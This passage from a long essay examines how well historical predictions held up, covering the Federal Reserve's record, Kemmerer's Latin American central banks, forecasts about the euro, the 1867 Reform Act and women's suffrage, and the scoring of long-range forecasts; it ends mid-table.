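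The bankers were right about political control in wartime. The Federal Reserve helped the Treasury borrow cheaply during the First World War and again from 1942, until an agreement in 1951 released it. Lindbergh's fear is harder to judge. Member banks still elect most directors of the regional reserve banks, but in 1935 Congress moved the important decisions towards the Board in Washington.

### Has the Federal Reserve failed?

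Shortly before the Federal Reserve's centenary, Selgin, Lastrapes and White (2012) compared its record with that of the decades before it. In *Has the Fed been a failure?* they conclude that money and the economy were less stable over the whole period since 1914 than in those earlier decades, and that even the period since the Second World War was not clearly better.

Their best evidence concerns prices. Goods that cost $100 in 1790 cost about $108 in 1913 and $2,422 in 2008. Inflation also became more persistent. Before 1914, high inflation in one quarter was a poor guide to inflation in the next, and price rises and falls roughly cancelled out over the years. Since 1947, high inflation has tended to continue, so forecast errors accumulate. Selgin and colleagues estimated that the variance of the error in forecasting the price level five years ahead was about a third lower after 1947 than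 before 1914. For forecasts thirty years ahead it was about a third higher, and for a hundred years ahead it was almost 50% higher. Which system someone prefers may therefore depend on how far ahead they need to predict prices.

Selgin and colleagues' evidence about output depends heavily on how historians reconstruct the nineteenth century, when nobody compiled national accounts. In the standard series, output fluctuated about half as much after 1947 as it did from 1869 to 1914. In a series by Nathan Balke and Robert Gordon it fluctuated about a third less, and in one by Christina Romer the two periods were almost the same. Selgin and colleagues lean towards Romer's series, but other economists accuse her of imposing modern patterns on old data. A century after the reform, economists still could not agree on what had happened before it, let alone what would have happened without it.

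They cite Andrew Jalil, who counted panics and found no evidence that panics became less frequent between 1914 and 1930. They restate this as no reduction at all, which is a stronger claim. The period is too short to reveal a modest improvement, and Gorton's finding about 1920 suggests there was one.

The replies are mostly about what caused the bad results. Scott Sumner, who also calls the founding a mistake, argues in Cato Unbound's *The Fed Was a Mistake. But Now That We Have It…* (2013) that the timing was terrible, because with two world wars coming, prices would probably have been unstable from 1913 to 1945 under any system. He does blame the Federal Reserve for the inflation of 1965 to 1981, which he says would clearly not have happened without it. The Institutional Economics blog post *Central Bankers Behaving Badly and Not So Badly* objects that monetary policy changed so much after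 1914 that the doctrines of each period explain the results better than the institution's existence does. On this view, the officials of the 1930s failed because they believed bad economics, and their successors learned better.

That reply is somewhat persuasive, since inflation fell and stayed low for decades after the early 1980s, and most economists credit better policy. But people can use it to excuse nearly anything if they blame every failure on a doctrine and credit the institution with every success. An advisor in 1913 could have warned that an institution that gives officials wide discretion exposes the country to whatever economists happen to believe.

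Selgin and colleagues concede that their comparison does not prove any particular alternative would have done better. In *Could the United States have had a better central bank?*, Bordo (2012) imagines that the Second Bank had survived Jackson, or that Congress had founded a central bank closer to the European models reformers admired. He thinks either could have improved on the actual record for financial stability, but calls the exercise speculation.

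Canada gives firmer evidence. It had no central bank until 1935, but it had a few large banks with many branches, and none of them failed in the Depression. Bordo and Wheelock, who are far from hostile to the Federal Reserve, also think the failure to reform America's small, isolated banks was crucial. Much of the debate in 1913 was about who should run a central bank, but the number and size of ordinary banks may have mattered as much.

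### The same advice in five countries

Edwin Kemmerer, a Princeton economist, was the best known of the "money doctors", experts who advised foreign governments about their finances. Between 1923 and 1931, Colombia, Chile, Ecuador, Bolivia and Peru founded central banks on his advice, with nearly the same rules. Politicians in these countries wanted foreign loans, and some wanted to copy the Federal Reserve, which was ten years old when Colombia founded its bank and had not yet faced a depression. *Money Doctors and Latin American Central Banks* (Flores Zendejas, 2021) compares how the five banks coped with the Depression.

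Each central bank had to keep the currency at a fixed value in gold. It had to hold gold, or foreign money convertible into gold, worth at least half of its notes and deposits (60 percent in Colombia). It could lend the government no more than 20 to 30 percent of its own capital. Bankers, farmers, merchants and, in some countries, trade unions had seats on the board so that no single interest would have a majority.

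At first the results were good. Inflation fell, and governments borrowed in New York and London. But domestic credit stayed scarce, which disappointed many of the merchants and farmers who had supported the reforms. Kemmerer thought commercial and mortgage banks should make long-term loans.

After 1929 the rules made the slump worse. When exports collapsed, gold flowed out to pay for imports and debts. A central bank at its 50 percent minimum reserve had to withdraw two pesos of notes and deposits for every peso of gold it lost. It also had to raise interest rates to keep gold in the country, just as firms and banks were running out of cash. The directors of Chile's central bank did this in 1931 although they knew it hurt the banks, and they regretted having no other tool. That December, delegates from several of these central banks met in Lima and resolved to stay on the gold standard.

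Since all five countries received much the same advice, their results should reveal how much the advice mattered. Flores Zendejas gives figures for four of them, and for three countries that had no central bank in the 1920s:

| Country (1929 = 100) | Kemmerer bank | Exports, 1932 | Output, 1932 | Output, 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Yes | 12 | 56 | 69 |
| Peru | Yes, from 1931 | 28 | 78 | 87 |
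| Colombia | Yes | 77 | 104 | 110 |
| Ecuador | Yes | 47 | 105 | 107 |
| Argentina | No | 63 | 86 | 90 |
| Brazil | No | 67 | 95 | 103 |
| Uruguay | No | 29 | 87 | 76 |

Average output in 1932 was 86 in the four countries with Kemmerer's banks and 90 in the other three. That gap is far smaller than the one between Chile and Ecuador, which had the same rules. A country's exports, and whether there was still demand for them, seem to have mattered more than its monetary institutions. The comparison is also imperfect because the other three countries, Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay, had been defending fixed exchange rates as well. They gave up sooner, while they still had plenty of gold, and the countries that had followed the money doctors gave up last.

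From 1931 governments began to set Kemmerer's advice aside. Chile raised the limit on its central bank's lending to the government from 20 to 80 percent of the bank's capital and reserves, and cut the minimum gold reserve from 50 to 35 percent. Chilean output rose by 23 percent in 1933, although exports were recovering too. Colombia is a more telling case because its output grew by about 6 percent that year while its exports fell by more than a quarter. But Colombia was also spending on a border war with Peru, so it isn't clear how much of the growth came from the new monetary rules.

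Kemmerer correctly diagnosed the problem of the early 1920s, but he kept prescribing the same remedy during the Depression. A 1936 memorandum to President Roosevelt opposed giving Kemmerer a seat on the Federal Reserve's board, on the grounds that he had warned "only" against inflation during the Depression and "never against deflation". Otto Niemeyer of the Bank of England criticised Kemmerer in May 1933 for neglecting local conditions, although Niemeyer himself had recommended rather similar central banks to Brazil in 1931 and to Argentina in April 1933.

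Kemmerer's limits on lending to governments would have seemed a dangerous mistake in 1935, but they looked wiser fifty years later. Bolivia in the mid-1980s and Peru at the end of the decade had hyperinflation after their governments used the central bank to pay for deficits. Between 1989 and 1993, Chile, Colombia and Peru made their central banks independent and restricted such lending again, this time without a gold standard. All five banks still exist, though Ecuador replaced its own currency with the US dollar in 2000.

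### What American economists expected of the euro

In 1989 a committee under Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, set out a plan for a European monetary union. At Maastricht in December 1991, governments agreed on the conditions for joining. Eleven countries locked their exchange rates in January 1999, and notes and coins followed in January 2002. Jonung and Drea (2008), in *The euro*, surveyed what American economists wrote about the plan from 1989 to 2002.

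Jonung and Drea's first draft covered about 190 publications, more than 140 of them by university economists and about 50 by economists at the Federal Reserve. A later version, Jonung and Drea (2009), covers about 170. They left out Europeans, even those working in America. The survey interprets the literature but does not score forecasts. A few prolific authors, such as Barry Eichengreen, Jeffrey Frankel and Martin Feldstein, wrote much of that literature, so the 170 publications represent far fewer than 170 independent opinions. Jonung worked for the European Commission, though the paper gives only the authors' own views.

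Most of the university economists were sceptical, and most of them relied on the theory of optimum currency areas, which Robert Mundell introduced in 1961. Suppose demand shifts from Italian goods to German ones. If Italy has its own currency, the currency can fall, which makes Italian goods cheaper abroad, and the Italian central bank can cut interest rates. With a shared currency neither is possible, and Italy has unemployment unless Italian wages fall, workers move to Germany, or a common budget sends money to Italy. Economists who use the theory weigh this risk against the savings from trading in one currency. Countries are good candidates for a shared currency if they trade a lot with one another, tend to boom and slump together, and have flexible wages, mobile workers or a common budget.

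Europe did badly on these tests. Eichengreen found that workers moved less between European countries than between American regions, and that real exchange rates within Europe varied three to four times as much. Europe also had nothing comparable to the federal taxes and payments that partly offset a fall in an American region's income. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Jeffrey Sachs estimated that when income in an American region falls by a dollar, its residents pay 34 cents less in federal tax and receive 6 cents more in federal payments, offsetting 40 percent of the loss. Tamim Bayoumi and Paul Masson put the figure at 28 percent.

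Economists at the Federal Reserve wrote shorter, more descriptive pieces about how the new central bank would work and when it would start. They were more favourable, though they expected delays. Fred Bergsten, a Washington economist outside the Fed, predicted that the euro would quickly rival or even surpass the dollar as the world's main reserve currency. William McDonough, president of the New York Fed, said in 1997 that any change would be gradual. McDonough's forecast was more accurate, since the euro still makes up only about a fifth of global official currency reserves and the dollar more than half.

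Jonung and Drea blame the theory for much of the pessimism. It compares a shared currency with freely floating ones, but European governments did not intend to let theirs float. They kept fixing exchange rates and then changing them under pressure, most painfully in 1992 and 1993. Peter Kenen made this objection at the time. The theory also assumes that sharing a currency doesn't change the economies involved. Frankel and Andrew Rose argued in the later 1990s that countries which share a currency trade more and begin to boom and slump together, so a group might become a suitable currency area after joining, though nobody knew how long that would take. This is Tocqueville's point about going concerns again.

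### It can't happen, it's a bad idea, it won't last

The economist Rudiger Dornbusch used these slogans to sort the American commentators into three camps. The claims are different kinds of forecast, so they need to be scored separately.

The forecast that monetary union "can't happen" was wrong. In 1992 Feldstein thought it highly improbable that Europe would begin the new century with a successful monetary union. Anna Schwartz, a leading monetary historian, saw no sign in 1993 that the plans would succeed. More careful forecasts were partly right. Patricia Pollard of the St. Louis Fed correctly wrote in 1995 that a start in 1997 was impossible and that a delay of at least two years was most likely. But she also called the chances of a full union before the end of the decade remote. Eichengreen and Jeffry Frieden correctly doubted in 1994 that all twelve countries then in the EU would join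 by 1999, though they wrongly expected a small northern group to go ahead outside the treaty. The sceptics knew that most countries did not meet the entry conditions, but they underestimated how much governments would do to meet them and how generously governments would interpret them.

"It's a bad idea" combines a forecast of the euro's effects with a value judgement, so it can't simply be scored as right or wrong. Feldstein's forecast was specific enough to examine. He expected a single interest rate to raise unemployment because the member countries had rigid wages, immobile workers and no common budget. There was little sign of this in the first ten years. Then in October 2009 a new Greek government announced that its deficit was far larger than its predecessor had admitted, and lenders began to doubt several other governments too. Unemployment rose to about 26 percent in Spain and over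 27 percent in Greece, where output fell by about a quarter. Neither country could devalue. Supporters reply that Greece had borrowed recklessly and that a falling drachma would have made its foreign debts harder to repay. Denmark and Sweden did well outside the euro, but Iceland, also outside it, had a disastrous banking collapse in 2008. Economists still disagree about whether the members would be richer without the euro, and some people value it as a step towards political union whatever its economic effects.

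The prediction that the euro won't last has been wrong so far. Twenty-one countries use the euro in 2026, after Croatia joined in 2023 and Bulgaria in January 2026, and no country has left. Most sceptics gave no date, so they can still say that it will end. Milton Friedman was more careful in 2002, when he called it "highly unlikely" that the euro would be a great success. His forecast could be right even if the euro survives, but it is nearly impossible to score.

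How accurate the forecasts looked also depended on when they were scored, and someone who scored them in 2009, 2012 and 2026 would have reached three rather different verdicts. In December 2008 Jonung and Drea wrote that the pessimistic forecasts had not come true and that the euro had caused no political turmoil. *It Can't Happen, It's a Bad Idea, It Won't Last*, the version published in a journal in 2010, still judged that the euro had "thus far" gone much better than many Americans had predicted. Within months Greece needed a rescue, and Ireland and Portugal followed. In 2012 many economists expected at least one country to leave, and the sceptics of the 1990s seemed to have been right. That July Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and borrowing costs fell. Greece came close to leaving in 2015 but stayed.

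Critics of the euro can fairly say that the sceptics identified the right weaknesses. Robert Inman and Daniel Rubinfeld wrote in 1992 that a single monetary policy needs a common budget to help regions in trouble. In the same year Eichengreen wanted to loosen the limits on the central bank's role in supervising finance. Charles Calomiris warned in 1998 that weak banks in Italy and Spain could help bring the union down. In 2012 Spain had to borrow from the other members to rescue its banks. Since then governments have created a permanent rescue fund and given the European Central Bank supervision of the largest banks, and in 2020 they agreed to borrow up to 750 billion euros together. They would hardly have needed these repairs if the original design had been sound. The European Union's ordinary budget is still only about 1 percent of its members' output.

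The sceptics' mistake was to treat the rules of 1991 as fixed. They understood how the strain would arise, but most assumed that governments would give up the currency before they changed the rules. Jonung and Drea were right that monetary union was a process, although in 2008 they did not expect the next stage to be so painful. Economists who wrote during the crisis had an easier task. Bordo had two years of it to learn from when Aaron Steelman of the Richmond Fed interviewed him during the 2011–12 academic year. He thought that the euro area's policies would need significant revision but that the single currency might survive in a modified form, and his forecast has held up well.

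## What supporters and opponents foresaw about the vote

Extending the right to vote changes who chooses the people who make every other rule. Opponents have therefore predicted trouble in almost everything governments do, and supporters have sometimes promised equally broad improvements. The Second Reform Act of 1867, which gave many British working men the vote, and votes for women each prompted long lists of such forecasts.

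### Lowe's warnings

In 1866 a man in an English borough, a town with its own members of parliament, usually needed to occupy property worth £10 a year to vote. William Gladstone, the Liberal finance minister, proposed lowering this to £7. Robert Lowe, another Liberal, helped defeat the bill. The next year a Conservative government, with Benjamin Disraeli leading in the Commons, passed a much broader bill. It gave the vote to nearly every male householder in the boroughs who paid local property taxes, and roughly doubled the electorate.

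According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lowe told the Commons on 13 March 1866 that a wider vote would do harm in two stages. He expected bribery, intimidation and disorder to increase first, because he thought the poorest existing voters were the most corrupt. Then working men would notice that they were a majority, "set up shop for [themselves]", and use their trade unions to take control of Parliament.

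The first stage happened but did not last. Bribery was widespread in the elections of 1868 and 1880, but Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and strict spending limits in 1883. Candidates' declared spending fell from about £1.7 million in 1880 to £1 million in 1885, although the electorate had nearly doubled. The second stage came slowly. In 1900 unions helped to found what became the Labour Party, which first won a majority in 1945.

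Lowe also thought many of the new voters would be Conservatives and would cost his own party seats. The Liberals won easily in 1868 and lost in 1874. Samuel Berlinski and Torun Dewan (2011) compared constituencies where the Act added many voters with those where it added few, and found no evidence that the change affected the Liberal vote.

On 26 April, again in Hansard, Lowe predicted that one franchise bill would follow another until the qualification excluded no one. A colleague had suggested the settlement would last fifty years. Lowe compared him to a man who rolls a stone down a mountain and decides beforehand how long it will take to reach the bottom. Parliament extended the vote again in 1884, to most women over thirty and all men in 1918, and to women on equal terms in 1928.

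His forecasts from foreign examples were worse. He expected a democratic Britain to abandon free trade because Canada, Victoria and the United States all had high tariffs. Britain kept it until the 1930s, and many poorer voters defended it because they wanted cheap imported bread. He also argued that democracies were more warlike, and said Britain could barely stop Victoria and New South Wales from fighting each other, but the two colonies joined a federation peacefully in 1901.

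Lowe made his longest list of predictions on 15 July 1867, when the Commons debated the Conservative bill for the last time (Hansard).

| Lowe's forecast, July 1867 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Counties get the same franchise as boroughs | Yes, 1884 |
| Small boroughs lose their seats | Yes, mostly in 1885 |
| A national system of schools | Yes, from 1870 |
| Army officers stop buying their commissions | Yes, 1871 |
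| New local bodies share power | Yes, from 1888 |
| Shorter parliaments | Yes, from seven years to five in 1911 |
| An elected second chamber | No |
| A prime minister elected by the people | No |
| Judges who follow popular feeling instead of the law | No |
| Soldiers demand to elect their officers | No |

If we treat all ten of Lowe's forecasts as certain, his Brier score is 0.4, worse than always saying 50 percent, though this is a little harsh because he hedged some of them. The correct forecasts mostly extended reforms already under discussion. In the wrong ones, he assumed that Britain would have to copy American institutions or adopt something more extreme.

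His best argument was that the bill was inconsistent. He said it gave people the vote on grounds of equality but set different rules for town and country, so the people it excluded would keep agitating. The radical John Bright, who supported the bill, agreed. He pointed out that a farm labourer on ten or twelve shillings a week could vote in the borough of East Retford, while a man in nearby Doncaster needed a house or land worth at least £16 a year.

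Lowe also helped some of his forecasts come true. He had said that Parliament must now "prevail on our future masters to learn their letters", and he was finance minister in the government that passed the Education Act of 1870 and ended the sale of army commissions.

### What the other side expected

Disraeli was right about the main point when he said, in *Disraeli's speech on the Reform Bill*, that he did not believe the country was in danger. But he also challenged his opponents to reopen the agitation, and they did so within a few years. He thought the House of Lords might well benefit from the Act, but it lost its veto over most legislation in 1911.

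His worst forecast was the number of new voters, which he put at 300,000 to 350,000. Viscount Cranborne, who had resigned from the cabinet over the bill, put it at up to 800,000 before deductions, and complained that Parliament was acting "absolutely in the dark". The borough electorate of England and Wales grew by about 700,000 in two years. Cranborne was less accurate about politics. He thought his party had fatally damaged itself, but he later led it, as Lord Salisbury, and was prime minister for more than thirteen years under the wider franchise.

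According to Lowe, the philosopher John Stuart Mill, then a Liberal MP, expected that working men in Parliament would put a school in every parish within a few years. The Education Act followed in 1870, but middle-class and aristocratic politicians passed it, perhaps with the new voters in mind. The first two working-class members did not enter Parliament until 1874.

Members also failed to foresee an immediate problem, even though they had debated the subject at length. Many landlords paid the local taxes themselves and added them to the rent, a practice called compounding. The Act abolished compounding, which caused new difficulties, as Carlisle points out in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*. Tenants resented the unexpected bills, and Parliament restored compounding in 1869.

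### Bagehot waits

Walter Bagehot, editor of *The Economist*, thought it was too early to judge the Act in 1872. In the introduction to the second edition of *The English Constitution*, he argues that a new constitution has its full effect only when people who did not grow up under the old one are running it. Politics had changed a lot since 1867, but he thought the main cause was probably a change of generation. Lord Palmerston and several other leaders of similar age had died or lost influence at almost the same time, and much younger men had replaced them.

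Parliament might have reformed the army and the schools in the early 1870s even if the franchise had stayed the same, which is a good objection to crediting Lowe with foreseeing the Act's effects. Lowe's list was reasonably accurate about what would happen after the Act, but nobody knows how much of it the Act caused.

Bagehot still feared that "both our political parties will bid for the support of the working man", and that the poor would combine as a class. Both happened to some extent. Parties competed over union rights, pensions and housing, although whether that was corruption or representation depends on one's values. Some evidence suggests that the bidding did not start at once. Toke Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta (2010) studied spending on health-related services such as sewers in English and Welsh towns between 1868 and 1886. Towns with a wider local franchise at first spent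 less, apparently because the new voters were taxpayers of modest means, and spending rose only where the franchise was wider still.

His conditional forecast about the House of Lords was better. He advised the Lords to give way whenever the Commons clearly had the nation's support, because a quarrel would leave two wealthy bodies asking poor voters to decide between them. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that taxed land and high incomes. After two elections, they lost their veto.

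### Napoleon, barbarians and Niagara

Lowe had supported his case in April 1866 by reading from a letter by the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay, who had championed the more limited Reform Act of 1832. Macaulay wrote it in May 1857 to Henry Randall, an American biographer of Jefferson. In *A Letter From Lord Macaulay*, he says purely democratic institutions must sooner or later destroy liberty, civilisation or both.

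He thought free land was only postponing this in America. One day New England would be as crowded as old England, with wages as low. Hungry workers in New York State would then elect a legislature, and they would choose a demagogue over a statesman who preached patience. The legislature would rob the rich, investment would collapse, and the distress would lead to more robbery. Either "some Caesar or Napoleon" would then take power, or barbarians bred by America's own institutions would lay the country waste in the twentieth century.

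The Depression was a fair test of most of this. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and voters in New York and elsewhere elected politicians who promised relief. Congress steeply raised taxes on the rich and cancelled contract clauses promising payment in gold, which Macaulay would surely have called a breach of public faith. But recovery followed, elections continued, and the country was far richer in 2000 than in 1900. A defender could say that Macaulay's condition was never met, because American wages never fell to British levels, but then the letter's forecast would not apply to the United States as it actually developed.

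In *Shooting Niagara* (1867), the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle compared the Reform Act to going over a waterfall. He predicted that democracy would run its full course, that the churches would dissolve in about fifty years, and that there would be unlimited free trade. He was right about democracy as far as the vote was concerned. The churches still had millions of members in 1917, and their steepest decline came after 1960. Carlyle and Lowe both expected the reform to be disastrous, but they made opposite predictions about trade.

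Carlyle also repeated an American's prediction that the people freed from slavery would probably disappear within a generation or two. The Black population of the United States rose from 4.4 million in 1860 to 9.8 million in 1910.

### Votes for women

Lowe had mocked Gladstone's case for reform by saying that it would justify giving the vote to all men "and perhaps the female" population. In May 1867 Mill proposed amending the bill to give women the vote on the same terms as men, and lost by 196 votes to 73. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and New Zealand did so in 1893. The Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to women throughout the United States in 1920, although southern states still kept most Black women from voting.

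Supporters and opponents of women's suffrage often predicted the same effects but disagreed about whether they were good. Brewers feared that women would vote to ban alcohol, and many temperance campaigners hoped they would. Party managers worried that women would vote as a bloc, which suffrage organisations promised they would do. Opponents also contradicted themselves. In a well-known pamphlet, the National Association Opposed to Woman Suffrage said both that married women could only double or cancel their husbands' votes and that women voters would bring "petticoat rule".

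| Prediction | Made by | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family life will suffer | Opponents | Divorce rose at similar times in countries that enfranchised women decades apart | No sign of it |
| War will end or become rare | Supporters | Two decades later, a second world war | Miss; smaller effect possible |
| Women will ban alcohol and clean up politics | Both | Prohibition came before the Nineteenth Amendment and ended after it | Mostly a miss |
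| Governments will spend more | Both | Most studies find increases | Probable hit |
| Women will vote as a bloc | Both | They voted much like the men around them | Miss |
| Women's votes will change nothing | Some opponents | Spending on health and schools rose | Probable miss |

The South African novelist Olive Schreiner made the strongest forecast about war, writing in 1911 that women's entry into government would herald the death of war. She was wrong, but a weaker version of her claim may be right. Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues (2020) combined survey experiments with records of international conflicts, and concluded that women's suffrage helps to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Their conclusion is uncertain because countries that gave women the vote became richer and joined alliances in the same decades.

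On bloc voting, J. Kevin Corder and Christina Wolbrecht (2016) estimated how women voted in ten American states. About 36 percent of eligible women turned out in 1920, compared with 68 percent of men, and the women who voted mostly supported whichever party already dominated their state.

The mistaken forecast that women would vote as a bloc affected legislation. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which paid for health education and clinics for mothers and babies, and historians think many members voted for it because they were afraid of the women's vote. By 1929 members had seen that women did not vote as a bloc, and they let the funding lapse. An evaluator who looked only at the first few years would have overestimated women's power as a separate group.

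### Measuring the effects

American states gave women the vote at different times, so economists can compare changes in states where women had just gained the vote with changes elsewhere in the same years. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), Grant Miller made this comparison for child mortality. He found that local spending on public health rose by roughly a third within a year or so, and that child deaths fell by 8 to 15 percent, or about 20,000 a year nationally. Only deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene can prevent fell, which makes a general rise in living standards a less likely explanation.

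John Lott and Lawrence Kenny (1999) made a similar comparison in *Did Women's Suffrage Change the Size and Scope of Government?*, using data from 1870 to 1940. They estimated that state spending rose by 14 percent immediately and by 28 percent after 45 years, as more women got used to voting. One objection to both studies is that a strong reform movement might have led a state both to enfranchise women and to expand its government. Lott and Kenny could partly answer this objection because the Nineteenth Amendment forced suffrage on states that had refused it, and spending rose there too.

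Most newer research supports the same conclusion. Celeste Carruthers and Marianne Wanamaker (2015) estimate that the Nineteenth Amendment caused up to a third of the growth in school spending between 1920 and 1940 in the southern states they studied. But white schools gained far more than Black ones, since most Black southerners still could not vote. Esra Kose, Elira Kuka and Na'ama Shenhav (2021) found that children from poor backgrounds stayed in school longer if they grew up after women gained the vote. Aidt and Bianca Dallal (2008) found that social spending in six western European countries rose in the short run by 0.6 to 1.2 percent of national income once women could vote.

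The size of the health effect is in doubt. D. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees (2022) found that clean water, sewage treatment and milk standards reduced deaths in 25 American cities much less than historians had believed. They did not test the door-to-door hygiene campaigns that Miller emphasises, so both findings can be right. Still, an advisor should treat 20,000 lives a year as an estimate from one good study.

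Neither supporters nor opponents precisely predicted the child mortality result. Some suffragists, such as the social reformer Jane Addams, argued that women would make cities cleaner and healthier because they already did that work at home. That forecast about one mechanism has held up better than the promises that the vote would end war.

### Switzerland says no

Swiss men voted on women's suffrage on 1 February 1959 and rejected it by 67 percent to 33. Only the French-speaking cantons of Vaud, Neuchâtel and Geneva had majorities in favour, and they soon let women vote in cantonal affairs. On 7 February 1971 Swiss men accepted women's suffrage nationally by 66 percent to 34. Appenzell Innerrhoden was the last canton to let women vote in cantonal affairs, after the federal supreme court overruled its men in November 1990.

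Switzerland was peaceful and prosperous in the 1960s, when it refused women the federal vote, and it stayed so after granting it in 1971. This counts against the more dramatic forecasts on both sides, but the refusal did harm the women who had no say. Until 1988, Swiss law made the husband head of the family. Voters approved a more equal marriage law in 1985 with about 55 percent in favour, and a survey taken afterwards suggested that most men had voted against it. This is rare evidence of how a vote would have gone without women, and if the survey was accurate, the law would have failed.

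Comparisons between cantons give limited evidence about the effects of women's suffrage. Geneva was urban and French-speaking, while Appenzell Innerrhoden was rural, Catholic and German-speaking, so a difference between them in 1980 could have many causes. Comparing each canton with its own past is better, but most cantons gave women the local vote within a few years of each other, and those that waited much longer were tiny. From 1971 women also voted on national laws everywhere, including in cantons that still excluded them from local politics.

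The results depend on the comparison. Burton Abrams and Russell Settle (1999) compared Switzerland before and after 1971 and estimated that women's suffrage raised social welfare spending by 28 percent. But the country also had a severe recession in the mid-1970s and a large increase in pensions, which women's votes may or may not have caused. Signe Krogstrup and Sébastien Wälti (2011) compared cantons and found that budget deficits fell when women could vote. The studies do not necessarily conflict, because women might have favoured both more spending and the taxes to pay for it. The claim that women's suffrage enlarged the state therefore needs separate evidence from the claim that it made the state spend more than it raised.

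### Arguments that keep coming back

The economist Albert Hirschman noticed that opponents of reform had used the same three arguments for two centuries. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he called them perversity, futility and jeopardy. The perversity argument is that a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim, as when Macaulay said that democracy would end in a Caesar. The futility argument is that a reform will change nothing, as in the claim that wives would double their husbands' votes. The jeopardy argument is that a reform will endanger something valuable that people already have. Lowe constantly warned of this danger to free trade, independent judges and a government answerable to Parliament.

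Hirschman then found matching arguments among reformers. One is that disaster will follow if nothing is done. According to Lowe, a minister named Edward Cardwell warned in 1866 that if Parliament refused the workers' moderate requests, the question would become how much the workers would take. Reformers also say that old and new reforms will always strengthen each other, and that history is on their side. Bright called the political changes of the time "inevitable" in every country.

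Warnings that a reform will backfire (perversity) or endanger an earlier gain (jeopardy) are sometimes right. France adopted votes for all men in 1848 and had an emperor by the end of 1852. But the warnings are weak evidence, because people repeat them whether or not the danger is real. Suppose that one reform in ten endangers an earlier gain, and that opponents warn of this in 95 percent of those cases and in 90 percent of the harmless ones. Hearing the warning then raises the probability of danger only from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. The same arithmetic applies to reformers who always warn of revolution.

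An advisor should weigh a prediction by how detailed it is. When Lowe said that unequal rules would keep agitation going, he named a cause, the people who would act on it, and what they would ask for. He gave no such detail when he claimed that democracy sweeps away every institution between the people and the throne.

### Is the vote a debt?

Lowe thought that much of the argument in 1866 was about whether working men were owed the vote, rather than what would follow if they got it. Gladstone had called the vote a "debt", and Lowe replied that one does not ask how a creditor will spend the money. He considered it ruinous to treat the vote as a debt, because he saw it purely as a means to good government, and he said there was no common ground on which to argue with people who disagreed.

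Lowe and Gladstone had a little more common ground than Lowe admitted. McGowan (2021) recounts that Gladstone said in an 1864 speech that those who wanted to exclude the working class permanently had to justify it. But he made an exception for personal unfitness and political danger, so a convincing forecast of disaster could still have counted against reform. Lowe's position was also awkward, because if votes are only a means, evidence that the existing voters govern badly is a reason to take away their votes. He did praise the law that had disenfranchised one group of poor voters.

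Evidence about the effects of suffrage can't establish that people are owed a vote. Miller's finding on child mortality is welcome, but women would have had the same claim to the vote if he had found nothing. Likewise, someone who dislikes large governments and accepts Lott and Kenny's figures has evidence of a drawback to women's suffrage, but the figures don't show that women should lose the vote. The Swiss court in 1990 relied on the constitution's guarantee of equal rights, which didn't require it to predict the effects of women voting.

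The two sides in 1866 also disagreed about who had to prove their case. Lowe said existing institutions should stand until someone showed that a change would improve them. Gladstone put the burden of proof on those who wanted to deny people the vote. When nobody can predict the effects with confidence, the choice of who bears that burden can decide the matter by itself. An advisor who recommends waiting for better evidence on a franchise bill is therefore siding with Lowe.

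## How accurate scored long-range forecasts have been

Historians remember Hamilton's forecast about electors and Lowe's warnings because the men were famous or the forecasts were striking. A fairer test of foresight is to ask a group of people for probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, wait, and score every answer. Few researchers have done this over more than five years. Nobody has done it for the effects of a constitution or a central bank, so an advisor has to judge how much the evidence from other forecasts applies to such institutions.

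### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for better evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a funder whose grants may take decades to show results. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* he explains why the many old forecasts in print are poor evidence of how well people forecast. They were often too vague to judge, such as Brutus's prediction that the states would "very soon" lose their powers. They also seldom included probabilities, and anyone who now guesses what a forecaster meant by "probably" may be influenced by knowing what happened.

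Even a precise forecast is hard to assess without a benchmark. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) asked a panel to judge the list, and it rated fewer than half of the forecasts as good and timely, though about 80 percent of those on computers and communications were. The overall result shows poor calibration if "very likely" means 90 percent. It could still be an impressive record, because nobody knows how many a sensible guesser would have got right.

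Muehlhauser adds that forecasters' incentives to be accurate were usually weak or unclear. The record is also harder to judge because people repeat successful forecasts, such as Burke's prediction of a popular general, and forget most of the failures.

### Bombs and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. At horizons of one to five years, he found that specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields and often struggled to beat simple base rates. He also asked a few participants about events 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of those forecasts could not be scored until 2022. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

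Participants estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would move or parts of particular countries would break away. The researchers wanted questions of medium difficulty, harder than whether Iceland would build a bomb but easier than who would be the American president in 25 years.

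Five of the 42 nuclear questions came true within 25 years. They concerned three countries, two of which were on the lists for both years: India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions came true, including the secession in Sudan and a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine.

When events are this rare, a score of 0.25 for always saying 50 percent is far too easy to beat. Tetlock and colleagues therefore used two tougher benchmarks. Suppose that a share b of the events happen. Someone who always says "no change" is wrong by 1 each time an event happens and by nothing otherwise, so their Brier score is b. Someone who always states the base rate scores

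b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b).

For the 25-year nuclear questions, b is 5/42, so the two benchmarks are about 0.12 and 0.10. The base-rate benchmark is unfairly good because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known what the base rate would be.

| Question and horizon | Share that happened | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
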